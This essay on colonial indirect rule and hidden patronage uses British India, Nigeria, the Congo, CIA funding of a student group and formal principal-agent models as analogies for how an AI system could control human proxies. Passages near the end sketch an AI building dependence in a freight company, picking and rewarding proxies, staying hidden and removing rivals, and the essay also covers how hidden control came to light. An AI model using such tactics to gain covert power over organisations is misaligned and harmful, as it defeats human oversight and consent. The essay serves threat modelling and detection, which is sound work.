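The British first worked out their methods of indirect rule in India. The East India Company, a trading company with its own army, kept a representative called a Resident at each important Indian court. Fisher (1984), in *Indirect Rule in the British Empire*, follows this system from 1764 to 1858, when the British Crown took over the Company's territories. In its mature form, one Resident controlled a whole state by giving its ruler "advice". Fisher compiled biographies of 615 British officials, virtually everyone who held such a political post over about nine decades.

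Hyderabad was the most important of these states. Its ruler, the Nizam, came from a line of Mughal governors who had become independent in practice. In a chapter of *Cooperation and Empire* that begins in about 1779, Bührer writes that the court saw the first British representatives as possible clients or, at best, auxiliaries. The representatives had to follow Indo-Persian rules of diplomacy, and the Nizam would deal with them only if they supplied troops to use against his Indian rivals.

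The British offered the Nizam little at first. In a letter of July 1789, which both sides later treated as a treaty, Governor-General Cornwallis promised him two battalions of at least 800 men each, with six cannon, whenever he asked. The Nizam would pay exactly what they cost, but he could not use them against the Company's allies, who included the Marathas, his most dangerous neighbours.

In 1795 the Marathas defeated the Nizam while the British stood aside. The Nizam then sent the two British battalions away and relied more on a corps led by French officers. He called the battalions back within months, when one of his sons rebelled, but he still had two suppliers of modern troops and could use each to bargain with the other.

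The Nizam gave up that choice in the treaty of September 1798. The British force grew to 6,000 Indian infantry, which cost him 2,417,100 rupees a year. If he fell behind on payments, the Company could deduct the money from the tribute it owed him for some coastal districts. He agreed to dismiss the French officers, break up their corps and employ no other Europeans without the Company's consent.

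Another treaty, in October 1800, raised the force to 8,000 infantry and 1,000 cavalry and stationed it permanently in the Nizam's territory. To pay for it, he gave the Company all the land he had gained from Mysore in 1792 and 1799 by fighting as Britain's ally. Previously he could withhold an instalment if he was unhappy with the service, but now the Company collected the revenue itself. He also agreed to consult the Company before negotiating with any other power and to accept its decision in his disputes with other powers.

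Bührer argues that this system grew out of the Nizam's own demand for soldiers, though historians often credit it to Richard Wellesley, the governor-general who made the treaties of 1798 and 1800. The British met that demand to take part in regional politics, and once the Nizam depended on the troops, they used his dependence to control him. Wellesley certainly wanted the French gone, but the system could develop as it did without anyone in 1779 foreseeing the result.

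James Achilles Kirkpatrick, who negotiated both treaties, had adopted Hyderabadi ways of living, married into the local aristocracy and converted to Islam. Bührer suggests that this may be why he could persuade the court, but it also made Wellesley doubt his loyalty and order an investigation that nearly ended his career. The Company therefore had a principal-agent problem with its own Resident as well as with the Nizam.

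Under the treaty of 1800, the Company declared that it had "no manner of concern" with the Nizam's children, relations, subjects or servants. Formally, he could choose his heir and ministers freely. When he died in 1803, the governor-general sent the Nizam's son, Sikandar Jah, a document recognizing the existing treaties, and within a week the new Nizam signed a declaration that they bound him too. The British had already gone much further in Awadh, in northern India, where in 1798 they deposed a young ruler who had reigned for a few months and installed an uncle who agreed to pay them more.

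The British also gained influence over who served the Nizam. According to Telangana360's *Hyderabad Treaty of Subsidiary Alliance* (2026), an official named Mahipat Ram wanted closer ties with the Marathas, which the British regarded as a breach of the alliance. He lost his post and eventually left the state. Chandu Lal, who got on with the Residents, was chief minister in all but name from 1808 to 1843, according to Leonard's *Bankers in Nineteenth Century Hyderabad State Politics* (1981). From 1812 the Nizam also paid for a second army, the Hyderabad Contingent, which had British officers and took orders from the Resident. He had already given up land for the first force.

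The cost of the Contingent helped to ruin the Nizam's finances. Indian Culture's *Economic crisis of the Nizams*, a page on an Indian government site, describes how Sikandar Jah borrowed from William Palmer's bank at absurdly high rates to maintain the troops. Leonard (2013), in *Palmer and Company*, disputes the bank's scandalous reputation and sees its partners as ordinary local bankers. Whatever the interest rate, the Nizam was borrowing to pay soldiers he did not command. In 1853 his successor gave up control of the rich province of Berar and other districts to cover the Contingent's costs and settle his debts to the British.

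The arrangement benefited the British four years later, in 1857, when much of northern India rose against them. Hyderabad stayed on their side, and its chief minister, Salar Jung, helped them keep order after a crowd attacked the Residency.

Historians disagree about whom ministers like Chandu Lal and Salar Jung were working for. Leonard (2003), in *Reassessing Indirect Rule in Hyderabad*, finds that historians who rely on British sources tend to call them enemies or stooges of the British, while those who rely more on local sources and oral history call them patriots who helped the Nizam fend off tighter control. Leonard considers this division too simple, and the same minister could well have been both, giving way on one matter to protect another. An AI system's proxies could also be hard to identify from their behaviour, given that historians still disagree about these ministers after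 two centuries and with a great many letters to study.

Residents' power varied from court to court, so Hyderabad can't be treated as a standard model. Wilkinson (2019) points out in *Weak Ties in a Tangled Web* that some Residents were little more than ambassadors, while the one at Delhi effectively ruled in place of the Mughal emperor. Wilkinson's dissertation, *The Residents of the British East India Company at Indian royal courts*, describes the growth of British influence between 1798 and 1818 as a messy series of experiments by officials who disagreed about what they were trying to build.

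### Strong emirs and invented chiefs

British officials then took the Indian model to Malaya and Africa. Lugard, who was born in India and had served in its army, referred to the model in his book *The Dual Mandate in British Tropical Africa*. He could apply it in Northern Nigeria because the emirates already had courts, district officials and taxes. After conquering Kano and Sokoto in 1903, the British replaced emirs who had fled or resisted, usually with members of the same ruling families, and claimed the right to appoint and dismiss all emirs. The emirs continued to judge cases and collect taxes. They passed a share of the revenue to the colonial government and later drew fixed salaries from official treasuries. A British resident in each province advised them.

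Lugard's system faced a severe test in 1906, when religious rebels at Satiru, near Sokoto, destroyed a small British-led force. The British had few other troops nearby, but the sultan of Sokoto, whom they had installed only three years before, sided with them. He had his own reason to do so, since the rebels rejected his authority as well as Britain's.

British support also made the emirs less answerable to everyone else. Before the conquest, an emir who abused his power risked revolt or removal by the sultan. Afterwards, he mainly had to satisfy the British resident.

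South-eastern Nigeria had few rulers of this kind. Among the Igbo and Ibibio, elders, heads of families, title societies and age groups shared authority, and in most communities no single person could give orders to the rest. From the 1890s, British officials chose individual men, gave each a certificate called a warrant and seated them on new local courts. These "warrant chiefs" judged cases and called out labour for roads, and in the 1920s they helped introduce direct taxation. Some had real standing, but others were men of little importance whom wary villagers had sent to meet the British. The court clerks, who could read and write English, often had more power than the chiefs.

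The British could withdraw a chief's warrant at any time, so the chiefs had strong reason to obey them. But the chiefs could get little willing obedience from anyone else. In Robinson's terms, they had a bargain with the British but hardly any with their own people. Anger at the chiefs' abuses contributed to the Women's War of 1929.

Ute Schüren and Ulrike Schaper both argue in *Cooperation and Empire* that colonial governments damaged the local authority they were trying to use by forcing it into simple categories. Schaper describes how German officials in Cameroon gave the title of chief to African leaders with very different positions, as if each had ruled and judged a centralized society. The officials knew so little that they sometimes had to accept a community's claim that the chief they had empowered had no right to the post.

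Patrons often had to choose between a strong partner they could not fully control and a weak one who could do little for them. People already obeyed an emir, which made him useful but also gave him something to bargain with. A warrant chief lacked that authority, so he was less useful and had little to bargain with. An AI system would face the same choice. If it pushed an unqualified manager to the top of the freight company, that person might follow all its advice and still be unable to win a board vote. The system would do better to help people whom their colleagues already respected, but those people could more easily do without its help.

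### What held the arrangements together

The empires in these cases repeatedly used six methods: choosing people with something to gain, protecting them from rivals, paying them, making them dependent, controlling what they knew, and borrowing their legitimacy. Each method also gave local intermediaries something to refuse or exploit.

Patrons looked for people who would gain from their help, such as the uncle in Awadh who got a throne. But what people want can change once they have what they were promised. In 1921 the British made Faisal, a prince from Mecca who had never been to Iraq, its first king. They expected him to rely on them because he had little following there. Myriam Yakoubi's chapter in *Cooperation and Empire* describes how he used his position between the British and the Iraqis to increase his own power, until the smooth cooperation the British had expected became a struggle.

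From the start, the Nizam had wanted protection from rivals. The danger for the patron was that a protected ruler could hand his unpopular work to the patron's soldiers. In 1798 the British insisted that their force was not for "trifling occasions" or for collecting revenue. By 1800 they had agreed that it could act against subjects who rebelled or withheld what they owed the Nizam, so he won part of that argument, though he gave up control of his foreign policy. Refusing to protect a ruler was also risky, as the British found when the Nizam turned to the French after 1795.

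Paying local officials worked best when their jobs were worth keeping. Ralph Austen compares well-paid local officials in colonial India and Africa and suggests that they were less corrupt than their reputation, because what they could steal was not worth the risk of losing their jobs. Alexander Keese found regular extortion and killings by African guards who policed the colonies for low pay, often far from home and with little support from their superiors. German officials complained that chiefs in Cameroon used their new courts to charge excessive fees. Local people could also pay the patron's own representative. During the Napoleonic Wars, planters on the French island of Martinique rewarded a governor who ignored his orders from Paris.

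In Hyderabad, dependence on the British did the most to keep the ruler cooperative, but even a dependent ruler could refuse many things. Leonard describes how Osman Ali Khan, the last Nizam, declined in 1917 and 1918 to join other princes in planning a common chamber. From 1921 he pressed for the return of Berar so persistently that in 1926 the viceroy declared that no Indian ruler could claim to negotiate with Britain as an equal. The Nizam kept asking and never got the province back, but in 1933 he won the right to fly his flag on its public buildings, a guaranteed 2.5 million rupees a year from its revenues, and the title "Prince of Berar" for his eldest son. His refusals took up British officials' time and cost some money, but they didn't threaten anything the British cared about much.

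The British could limit whom the Nizam negotiated with, but they had less control over information. Their Residents depended on Indian secretaries, called munshis, to write their Persian letters, interpret for them and arrange their audiences. In 1799 the Resident at Poona learned of a supposed plot against the Nizam because his munshi had a friend in a rival ruler's service. The Resident could not easily have checked the story himself. Wilkinson finds that the Company worried about how much to delegate to munshis and whether it could hold them to account, although the munshis bore most of the risk when things went wrong. The court clerks of south-eastern Nigeria had a similar advantage over both the chiefs and the British.

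Finally, the British governed through authority that belonged to someone else. People in Hyderabad obeyed the Nizam, so the British did not have to persuade them to obey a foreigner. Court ceremony helped to shift some of that authority to the British. Fisher argues in *The Resident in Court Ritual* that formal meetings between rulers and Residents both reflected the balance of power and helped to change it, as Residents introduced new symbols. But a ruler could withhold his public approval, and a patron could weaken the authority it relied on. Schüren describes how the Spaniards in Yucatán recognized Maya leaders as legitimate while undermining the military and religious roles that had helped to make them so. Legitimacy was also hard to create. At Faisal's coronation in Iraq, the band played "God Save the King" because the country had no national anthem.

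### What an AI system could supply

The Residents' main weakness was that they usually knew less about a state than the people they advised. Knowledge would be an AI system's main strength, because an AI adviser that read a company's accounts, messages and forecasts could know more than any of its managers. It would still miss what people said in private or chose not to write down. Colonial officials sometimes had to guess which villager was a chief, but an AI system would have less need to guess whom to work through because it could try out many possible proxies at once.

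An AI system could create dependence without force, and the Hyderabad treaties suggest how. The Nizam bought a useful service, dismissed the other supplier, and then paid in a way he could not easily stop. The freight company could take the same steps for sensible reasons. It might start by using the system's forecasts, close its own forecasting department to save money, and later sign a ten-year contract that gave the system control of the budget for its own servers. Closing the department would be the step to watch, because until then the company could easily stop using the system.

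An AI system without a bank account would have more trouble paying a proxy in cash than rewarding one in other ways, such as providing better results and letting that person take the credit. It might borrow legitimacy more easily than the British did, since employees would see only the manager's signature. But if it stayed hidden, it could not openly recognize a proxy as the rightful holder of an office, the way the governor-general could recognize a new Nizam.

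An AI system's lack of military force would limit the protection it could offer a proxy. It could help the proxy win an argument, a promotion or a lawsuit, but it could not send 6,000 soldiers. Losing that help for refusing to cooperate would be a serious threat only to a proxy who could not manage without it. Formal models cover how a patron should combine threats and rewards.

Some of the force could come from courts, which enforce contracts regardless of which party an AI system favours. The freight company might therefore have to honour its ten-year agreement even after it came to regret it. A proxy who ran a police force or a ministry would provide more force. Relying on others in this way would make the AI system's position depend on people who could use the same force against it.

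The colonial cases cannot show how long such arrangements would last without force, because the British nearly always had troops nearby. The closest match is Hyderabad before 1798, when the British were one of several suppliers of military support and had no permanent army in the state. The Nizam turned to the French when the British let him down. He later agreed to dismiss the French, but British troops surrounded and disarmed the French-led corps. An AI system without troops of its own would have to remove its competitors by persuasion or find people willing to remove them.

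## How indirect and hidden control came to light

Everyone at the Nizam's court knew the British were there. They had a Resident in the city and thousands of soldiers nearby. Most indirect rule was open in this way, because a ruler's subjects could see who had defeated or protected him. People, often those in Europe, later learned how far the control went, what harm it did, or how little the governed had agreed to it.

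Completely hidden patrons are rarer. Of the five cases here, only the CIA's funding of an American student organization clearly involved one, and that was covert politics rather than imperial government.

### Shipping records from the Congo

King Leopold II of Belgium ruled the Congo Free State as his own possession from 1885, after promising other governments free trade and humane rule. His regime obtained rubber and ivory through forced labour, hostage-taking and killing. Leopold concealed these abuses for years behind a reputation as a philanthropist, and a shipping clerk helped to expose them with trade figures. Because the regime relied mainly on direct coercion, it offers little evidence about how a patron keeps local rulers cooperative.

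The clerk, E. D. Morel, worked for Elder Dempster, a Liverpool company whose ships carried the Congo's trade. In 1897 he was still asking the British public for "a little generosity" towards the Free State's "occasional repression", according to *A ‘Crisis of Whiteness’ in the ‘Heart of Darkness’* (Lösing, 2020). He changed his mind after studying the records.

Morel reasoned that traders in a tropical colony paid for its produce with imported goods, so over several years imports and exports should roughly balance. The Congo's imports should have been even higher, because the state was also bringing in railway materials, steamboat parts and supplies for an army of nearly 20,000. But between 1899 and 1902 the Congo exported about £7.4 million of goods and imported only £3.5 million. By Morel's estimate, about £2.6 million of those imports went to the administration, its soldiers and its hired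 workers, which left £0.9 million to pay for all the exports. The people who gathered the rubber were getting almost nothing for it, and since nobody would do such work for so little, someone had to be forcing them.

Morel had more evidence than the surplus of exports, which could have come from a profitable colony sending money home to its investors. The ships' manifests showed that they regularly took large quantities of rifles and ammunition to the Congo and brought back more rubber and ivory than the Free State reported. Leopold's decrees had also made the produce of most of the country state property and treated anyone who bought it from local people as a receiver of stolen goods, so there was hardly any lawful trade left that could have paid the gatherers.

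The Congolese had known this from the start, and some missionaries had known it for years. Lösing dates the missionaries' first published reports of mutilation and hostage-taking to October 1895. Leopold responded by appointing six missionaries to a commission for the protection of the natives, and the commission's members soon announced that conditions had improved. The missionary societies feared the state's hostility and thought some of their own evidence "too hot" to circulate widely. For several years, newspapers wrote much less about the Congo.

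Morel first took his findings to the head of Elder Dempster, who spoke to Leopold and came back with a promise of reform. In 1900 Morel published a series of articles in a British weekly, and the next year he left the company. British merchants joined the campaign from 1902, partly because Leopold's system shut them out of the Congo, and Liverpool traders helped pay for Morel's newspaper. In May 1903 the House of Commons asked the government to consult the other powers, and the British consul Roger Casement then spent about three months collecting testimony in the interior. The government published his report in February 1904. Leopold handed the colony to Belgium in 1908. That was 13 years after the missionaries' first reports, and by then his regime had killed or maimed a vast number of people.

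Morel could tell from the figures that someone was using force, but not who was suffering or how. Casement learned this from Congolese witnesses, although missionaries translated for him and one historian has called his report missionary propaganda. Lösing also disputes the heroic reputation of the reformers, who mostly wanted a better-run colony and often wrote about Africans in racist terms. Their motives do not change Morel's calculations, but they help explain why Europeans listened to Morel, a shipping clerk, before they listened to the Congolese.

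### The Nawab of Arcot's creditors

Accounts had also raised suspicions in India more than a century earlier. Muhammad Ali, the Nawab of Arcot, ruled the Carnatic, in south-eastern India, under British protection. To pay for that protection and his wars, he borrowed at high interest from East India Company employees at Madras and pledged them the taxes of whole districts. His creditors therefore had a private reason to want him to gain territory.

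In 1773 the East India Company's troops conquered the neighbouring kingdom of Tanjore for the Nawab of Arcot. When the directors in London ordered the Company to give Tanjore back to its ruler, Paul Benfield, an employee with an official salary of a few hundred pounds a year, claimed that he had lent more than £200,000 on the security of Tanjore's crops and revenues. In August 1776 members of the Madras council arrested their governor, Lord Pigot, who was carrying out the directors' order. He died in custody the next year.

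The scandal made the debts notorious in London, and in 1784 Parliament told the Company's directors to investigate them. The government's new Board of Control instead ordered payment from the Carnatic's revenues without a full inquiry. On 28 February 1785 Edmund Burke, an opposition member of Parliament who had spent years studying the Company's records, spoke for a motion to make the government produce its papers on the decision. He argued that the Nawab and his creditors were colluding. By his account, the Nawab acknowledged debts for money he had never received, the creditors used their influence on his behalf, and the people of the Carnatic paid. Burke published the speech that year as *Mr. Burke's speech, on the motion made for papers*, with an appendix of documents almost as long as the speech.

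The Commons rejected the motion, and the payments went ahead. Burke's suspicions look sound in retrospect. In 1805, commissioners began examining a later set of claims against the Nawabs, and they eventually rejected more than nine-tenths of them by value.

The Company openly controlled the Nawab and appeared to be his patron, which concealed that some of its employees were using his debts to steer the Company. Anyone who read only the treaties would have missed this.

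Burke next turned to Warren Hastings, who had governed Bengal until 1785. One of the main charges concerned Awadh, whose ruler had seized treasure from his mother and grandmother to pay what he owed the Company. Formally this was the act of an Indian prince, but Burke held Hastings responsible because Hastings had pressed the prince to do it. Much of Burke's information came from Philip Francis, who had lost a long struggle with Hastings on the Bengal council and been wounded by him in a duel. The Commons impeached Hastings in 1787. The House of Lords tried him from 1788 to 1795 and acquitted him on every charge.

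Francis knew where to look for evidence because he had served on the council with Hastings, but his hatred of Hastings gave the defence an easy way to discredit him. The trial also dealt only with Hastings's guilt, so the Lords could acquit him without deciding whether a protected prince was free to refuse British "advice".

### What the British missed in 1857

In May 1857 Indian soldiers of the East India Company's Bengal army mutinied at Meerut, near Delhi, and a revolt spread across much of northern India. The Company, the patron in this case, had failed to see how little its subjects consented to its rule.

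Since January, soldiers had objected to new rifle cartridges that they believed were greased with cow and pig fat. Villagers had also been passing chapatis, a flatbread, from one village to the next, and officials never established why. Warning signs like these are easier to recognize in hindsight, and the chapatis may have had nothing to do with the revolt.

The historian Christopher Bayly's *Empire and Information* (1996) studies British intelligence-gathering in India. Earlier Indian rulers had heard news through ties of family and religion. *All ears to the ground*, a review of the book in Times Higher Education, explains that the British had no such ties and few settlers, so they depended on Indian scribes, spies and message runners. These informants helped the British conquer much of the country. But officials often misinterpreted what they heard, and Bayly argues that this contributed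 to their failure to anticipate the revolt of 1857. Indians also had their own networks of debate and communication, which the British only partly understood.

In 1856 the British had also deposed one of their intermediaries, the king of Awadh, and put their own officials in his place, although many of the Bengal army's soldiers came from Awadh. The region became one of the main centres of the revolt.

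The British crushed the rebels with great violence. In 1858 the Crown took over from the Company and promised the remaining princes not to annex their states. The case is only indirect evidence about rule through local rulers, because the revolt began in the Company's own army and was strongest in places the British governed directly. Several princes, including the Nizam, helped put it down.

### The Women's War of 1929

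The people of south-eastern Nigeria had complained for decades about the warrant chiefs the British had appointed, but the colonial government did not grasp the depth of their anger until late 1929. According to a report by the scholar Margery Perham in the American Historical Association's *Riot or Rebellion*, the government was congratulating itself on how well it had introduced direct taxation when the trouble began.

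The Women's War of 1929 in southeastern Nigeria started at Oloko, where a warrant chief named Okugo, acting on British instructions, sent a man called Emeruwa to count people and property. Women concluded that the government was about to tax them too. Officials denied it, but the women had good reason to be suspicious, because an earlier count had come before the tax on men.

They marched to both men's compounds, where they sang and danced with palm fronds in their hands. This was a traditional way of shaming a man, known as "sitting on" him. The district officer tried to calm them by jailing Okugo and Emeruwa, but this encouraged them. At least 25,000 women joined the protests, according to BlackPast's *Aba Women's Riots*. They forced some warrant chiefs to resign and burned down many of the courts where the chiefs sat.

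Troops opened fire on eight occasions and killed 55 women, according to History Today's *The Women's War Breaks Out*. In one of the worst shootings, at Utu Etim Ekpo on 15 December, a platoon of 26 men with rifles and a light machine gun killed 18 women and wounded 19. A member of Parliament later reminded the government that a commission of inquiry had found this shooting was not justified, according to the record of debates in Hansard (1930).

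The commission's report also revealed that the authorities had been "completely oblivious" to Igbo women's political institutions, in the words of The Gale Review's *‘Sporadic riots’ and ‘false reports’*. Women had their own meetings and ways of punishing men, but officials had looked for chiefs and had therefore dealt with men. Because officials did not know about these institutions, they did not recognize the women's protest as organized.

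The revolt brought reform, though probably not as quickly as some accounts suggest. British Online Archives' *Document of the Week* dates the abolition of the warrant chiefs to 1930 and adds that the government appointed women to the local courts. But in February 1931 a minister told Parliament only that the government had accepted various proposals "for early adoption" (Hansard, 1931).

The women opposed taxation as well as the chiefs, and one group wanted all white men to go home so that the land could be as it was before. Their revolt showed the British that people hated the chiefs. The British had failed to learn this from their own chiefs, who had little reason to report it.

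### The CIA and the student association

The US National Student Association represented student governments at more than 300 colleges. In February 1967 Americans learned that it had secretly taken money from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) for about 15 years. The CIA wanted an American group that could compete with Communist student organizations abroad. It gave the association about $3.5 million, according to Michael Warner's internal CIA history, *Hearts and Minds* (1999), and the association's officers gained prestige and influence.

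The CIA paid the money to foundations that existed mainly on paper, some of them run by lawyers from their offices. These gave it to genuine foundations, which then made grants to the association. According to Warner, the weakness of this design was that the association needed a source of money it could name in public. The foundations therefore had to be real enough to file tax returns, and in the end the source could not be both plausible and secret.

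Most of the association's members did not know about the CIA's role, but some of its leaders did. In *NSA's 15-Year Lie Was Finally Too Much*, a 1967 article in Harvard's student newspaper, Kramer reports one account of how the CIA recruited these leaders. The CIA secretly checked a promising student's background, and then someone who already knew about its role invited the student to a private talk and asked the student to sign a security oath. The student learned only after signing that the CIA was involved and that revealing this could mean 20 years in prison. The chairman of the association's supervisory board called this a trap. But 12 former presidents of the association signed a public letter saying that they had known about the CIA and had kept their independence, and several recalled the work as a patriotic duty.

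People inside the government saw the risk of exposure early. A 1961 White House memorandum called the thin cover of such groups a "real hazard". By 1962 tax officials had warned the CIA that computerized records and closer audits would eventually expose the payments. The CIA's general counsel pressed for changes, but the office that ran the network dismissed the concern as exaggerated.

The CIA's secret funding through foundations first became public by accident. In 1964 Congressman Wright Patman was investigating tax-exempt foundations when the tax authority told him privately that one of them, the J. M. Kaplan Fund, had passed money for the CIA. Patman asked the agency for details, and an official promised to return with more information but never did. On 31 August Patman, angry at this, named the fund in an open hearing, along with eight others that had given it money. The CIA and the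 tax authority quickly persuaded him to say no more, and attention faded. When the full scandal broke, Time's *The Administration* called the outcry in Congress "curiously belated", since Patman had revealed the method two and a half years before.

Nobody at the CIA realized how much was already public. Some genuine foundations had filled in their tax forms incorrectly, so anyone who checked the right file could find the CIA's paper foundations among their donors. In October 1966 an internal study finally warned that the CIA's grants were conspicuously large, that they clustered in the small field of international activities, and that each one led to the others.

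By then the association's president, Philip Sherburne, who wanted to end the relationship with the CIA, had broken his oath of secrecy. In March 1966 he told his fundraiser, Michael Wood, about the agency's funding. Wood then had to replace that money without telling the board why it was disappearing. The board found him incapable of doing his job, and he lost it in September. He took a 50-page memorandum to *Ramparts*, a left-wing magazine.

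*Ramparts* attributed this to Wood's conscience, while Warner suspects revenge. Kramer emphasizes Wood's frustration that his board blamed him for a shortage he was not free to explain. The magazine's researchers found independent evidence that supported his account. In 1964, a Boston foundation had received $6,000 from one of the funds Patman had named and had given the association exactly the same amount. Other gifts matched in the same way.

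The association's president confirmed the story to the *New York Times* on 13 February, just before *Ramparts* could publish it, and the government admitted the funding the next day. Within a week, reporters following the same grants had exposed CIA support for dozens of other organizations. In March a government panel recommended ending covert funding of American educational and voluntary groups. Warner finds that few if any careers at the CIA suffered. The student association survived and gained members.

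Tracing the money could not show how much the CIA had controlled. Warner concludes that the CIA never controlled the association, though a history written for the CIA might be expected to take a mild view. Todd Gitlin and Bob Ross, two critics on the left, complained in 1967 that the association's free debates and small concessions had kept radicals busy and stopped them from questioning its purpose. If they were right, the CIA could have benefited without giving an order, and payment records would not have shown it.

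### Which routes worked, and how soon

Financial and trade records offered the best chance of discovering hidden control early. Trade statistics and ships' manifests contained evidence against Leopold, and tax files contained evidence against the CIA, for years before anyone drew the right conclusion. Morel understood the trade records because he knew what normal African trade looked like, while Patman came across the CIA evidence when he was looking for tax abuse. In *Control of the CIA*, Congressman Ryan (1967) proposed making discovery less dependent on luck by requiring every tax-exempt organization to publish its sources of income each year.

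But accounts rarely forced anyone to act. Burke lost his motion, attention to Patman's disclosure faded, and Morel needed allies and an official inquiry. Wood was decisive in 1967 because he could tell reporters which organization to investigate, and they could check his claims against tax records. Defectors can only expose an arrangement they know about, which would be a serious limitation if most of an AI system's proxies were unwitting.

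Rivals often noticed early because they were losing something. British merchants resented Leopold's monopoly, and Francis had wanted Hastings's job. Rivals also had the money or position to be heard. But they may exaggerate, and people with access to the truth may keep quiet when they have something to lose by speaking, as the missionary societies did.

Popular revolt came late and led to the most deaths. It was also the only one of these routes that the governed could take without help from someone powerful. The British could not have learned from any set of accounts that women in Oloko saw a census as a threat.

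Outside investigators mostly confirmed what others had already found. Casement's investigation came after reports by missionaries and Morel, and the Nigerian commission came after the shootings. The investigators' authority made denial much harder, but only if they were independent enough to report bad news. Leopold's own commission of missionaries had helped him suppress the story.

None of these routes worked early enough to prevent most of the harm. In the Congo and the CIA case, the longest delay came after someone had the essential facts, because the people who had them were afraid, had something to lose or could not get powerful people to listen.

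### The arrangements nobody found

All five cases are known because something went wrong for the patron. The record omits any hidden arrangement that lasted until everyone involved had died, or that ended quietly when it was no longer useful. The five cases therefore don't show that hidden patrons usually get caught, or that their arrangements typically last about 15 years. The known cases probably also involve larger sums, more careless paperwork and more determined enemies than the unknown ones.

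The CIA's network nearly stayed hidden. The internal study of October 1966 credited "incredible good fortune" with having prevented full disclosure until then. Warner thinks the most remarkable thing about the network is that it survived long enough to affect the Cold War, given how badly its managers had hidden it. A more careful patron might have kept such a network secret without relying on luck.

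The week after the *Ramparts* story offers a rare look at what such a record can leave out. One organization had a defector, Wood, and dozens of others were exposed largely because they had taken money through the same foundations. Rumours about some of them had circulated for years without exposing them. If the CIA had paid each group through a separate channel, Wood's memorandum might have exposed only his own organization.

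## Formal models of ruling through someone else

Formal models can apply even to arrangements that nobody discovered, because they start from incentives rather than known cases. An economist specifies what a patron and an intermediary each want, what each can see and who acts first, then works out what they would do. Several of the usual assumptions would not hold for an AI system.

### Hidden effort and doubtful promises

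Suppose an empire faces the principal-agent problem in its simplest form: it asks a border chief to prevent raids, and it can see the raids but not the patrols. A large raid happens in one year out of ten if the chief patrols, and in four years out of ten if the chief stays at home. After a large raid, the empire can't tell whether the chief was lazy or unlucky.

If the empire punishes the chief after every large raid, patrolling lowers his yearly chance of punishment from 40% to 10%. If he loses 3 a year by patrolling, he must lose at least 10 from each punishment for patrolling to be worthwhile, because 30% of 10 is 3. Even if he patrols as the empire asked, he will still be punished about one year in ten.

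The empire also has a *commitment problem*, the difficulty of making a promise or threat believable when whoever made it will later gain by breaking it. A punitive expedition is expensive, risks soldiers' lives and cannot undo a raid, so after a raid the empire would rather not send one. If the chief expects this, he has no reason to patrol. Promised rewards have the same weakness, because after a quiet year the empire would rather keep its gold. Unlike an employer and an employee, an empire and its client have no court to enforce a contract, so each keeps its word only if the other's future cooperation is worth more than what it would gain by cheating now.

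### A patron with an army

Padró i Miquel and Yared (2012), in *The Political Economy of Indirect Control*, put these problems into a single model. It has a patron, such as an imperial government, and a local intermediary who is better at keeping order. They repeat the following sequence indefinitely:

1. The patron decides whether to intervene by force or leave the intermediary in charge.
2. If the patron leaves him in charge, the intermediary secretly chooses high or low effort. High effort costs him something.
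3. A disturbance follows, such as a riot, a raid or a shortfall in taxes. Everyone sees its size, and large disturbances are more likely after low effort.
4. If the patron intervenes instead, it deals with the disturbance itself and chooses an intensity of force, *i*.

At zero intensity, the patron still uses some force, but only as much as it needs to limit the immediate trouble, such as a curfew in the neighbourhoods that riot. Higher intensity, such as a curfew across the whole region, hurts the intermediary and puts a greater burden on the patron without making disturbances less likely.

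Both sides do better when the intermediary works hard than when the patron intervenes. The intermediary would do even better if it were idle and left alone, but the patron would rather do the job itself than allow that. If they met only once, the intermediary would have no reason to work, so the patron would rule directly, with *i* = 0. Indirect rule can do better than direct rule only because the two sides expect to meet again.

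Padró i Miquel and Yared find that costly interventions keep recurring even under the patron's best policy. The relationship settles into alternating phases of cooperation and punishment. During cooperation, the intermediary works hard and the patron leaves him alone until a disturbance exceeds some threshold. The patron then punishes him for a while with more force than the disturbance requires. The extra force does nothing about the disturbance itself, and the intermediary was almost certainly working. The patron punishes him anyway because he would stop working if bad luck were always an acceptable excuse.

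The punishments must also be temporary. A patron that could bind itself to future actions would threaten to punish forever, because it would need to carry out the strongest threat least often. It would also promise an intermediary with a good enough record that he could stop working and never face intervention again. Neither commitment is believable, because the patron would eventually do better by switching to ordinary direct rule. A patron that can't bind itself will spend resources on a harsh punishment only if it expects cooperation to follow.

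This creates a trade-off between intensity and duration. The more the patron spends on force, the sooner cooperation has to resume to justify the spending, so harsher punishments must be shorter. Up to an intensity *i*\*, more force makes the whole punishment worse for the intermediary. Beyond *i*\*, the shorter duration outweighs the added force, and the punishment becomes milder overall. The patron does best at *i*\*, because the worst believable punishment is also the one it can use least often. In the border example, raising the chief's loss from punishment from 10 to 20 would let the empire overlook half of the large raids and still keep him patrolling.

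In the model, if keeping order becomes harder for the intermediary, perhaps because his own people have turned against the patron, interventions become harsher, more frequent and shorter. If force becomes easier for the patron to use, they become harsher but less frequent. If both sides care enough about the future, interventions almost never happen. A relationship that rests on force can therefore stay peaceful for a long time. Rome stationed no troops in Judea under King Herod, for example, although the area later needed up to three legions.

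Padró i Miquel and Yared compare the model with Rome's frontier in Germany. In AD 9 Arminius, a nobleman of the Cherusci whom Rome had made a citizen, destroyed three Roman legions. Rome answered with a brutal campaign from AD 14 to 16. Then the emperor Tiberius recalled his commander, remarking that he had achieved more in Germany by policy than by force. Rome went back to holding the tribes responsible for raids and sent further expeditions in 21, 42 and 50. It also made a nephew of Arminius king of the Cherusci. This cycle resembles the one in the model, but Arminius was an open rebel, while the model is mainly about intermediaries who may only have been unlucky. The case is also a weak test of the model because Padró i Miquel and Yared chose it as an illustration.

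A more serious weakness is that both sides would gain from cancelling a punishment as soon as it was due. Padró i Miquel and Yared acknowledge in a footnote that if the two sides could always renegotiate in this way, the cooperative arrangement would not survive and only direct rule would remain. The model also treats all possible intermediaries as identical and the world as unchanging, so it cannot explain how indirect rule begins or ends.

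### What loyalty is worth to the proxy

A proxy deciding whether to betray a patron has to compare the immediate gain from betrayal with the gains from many years of loyalty. Economists make this comparison using a *discount factor*, the value today of one unit received one period from now.

The following numbers are an illustration. A proxy gets 10 a period from the patron and has a discount factor of 0.9, so the next payment is worth 9 today, the one after it 8.1, and so on. If the payments are certain to continue, together they are worth

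10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100.

Now suppose that the proxy has only an 80% chance each period of being kept on. Each future payment then counts for 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of the one before it, and the total falls to

10 / (1 − 0.72) ≈ 36.

If the proxy had nothing else to gain or lose, a reward for disclosing the arrangement would have to exceed 100 to tempt him in the first case, but only about 36 in the second. Fear of prosecution would raise the reward needed, and a bad conscience would lower it. To make loyalty worth 100 again, the patron would have to pay 28 a period, almost three times as much, so a fairly small amount of insecurity can make a proxy much more expensive to keep.

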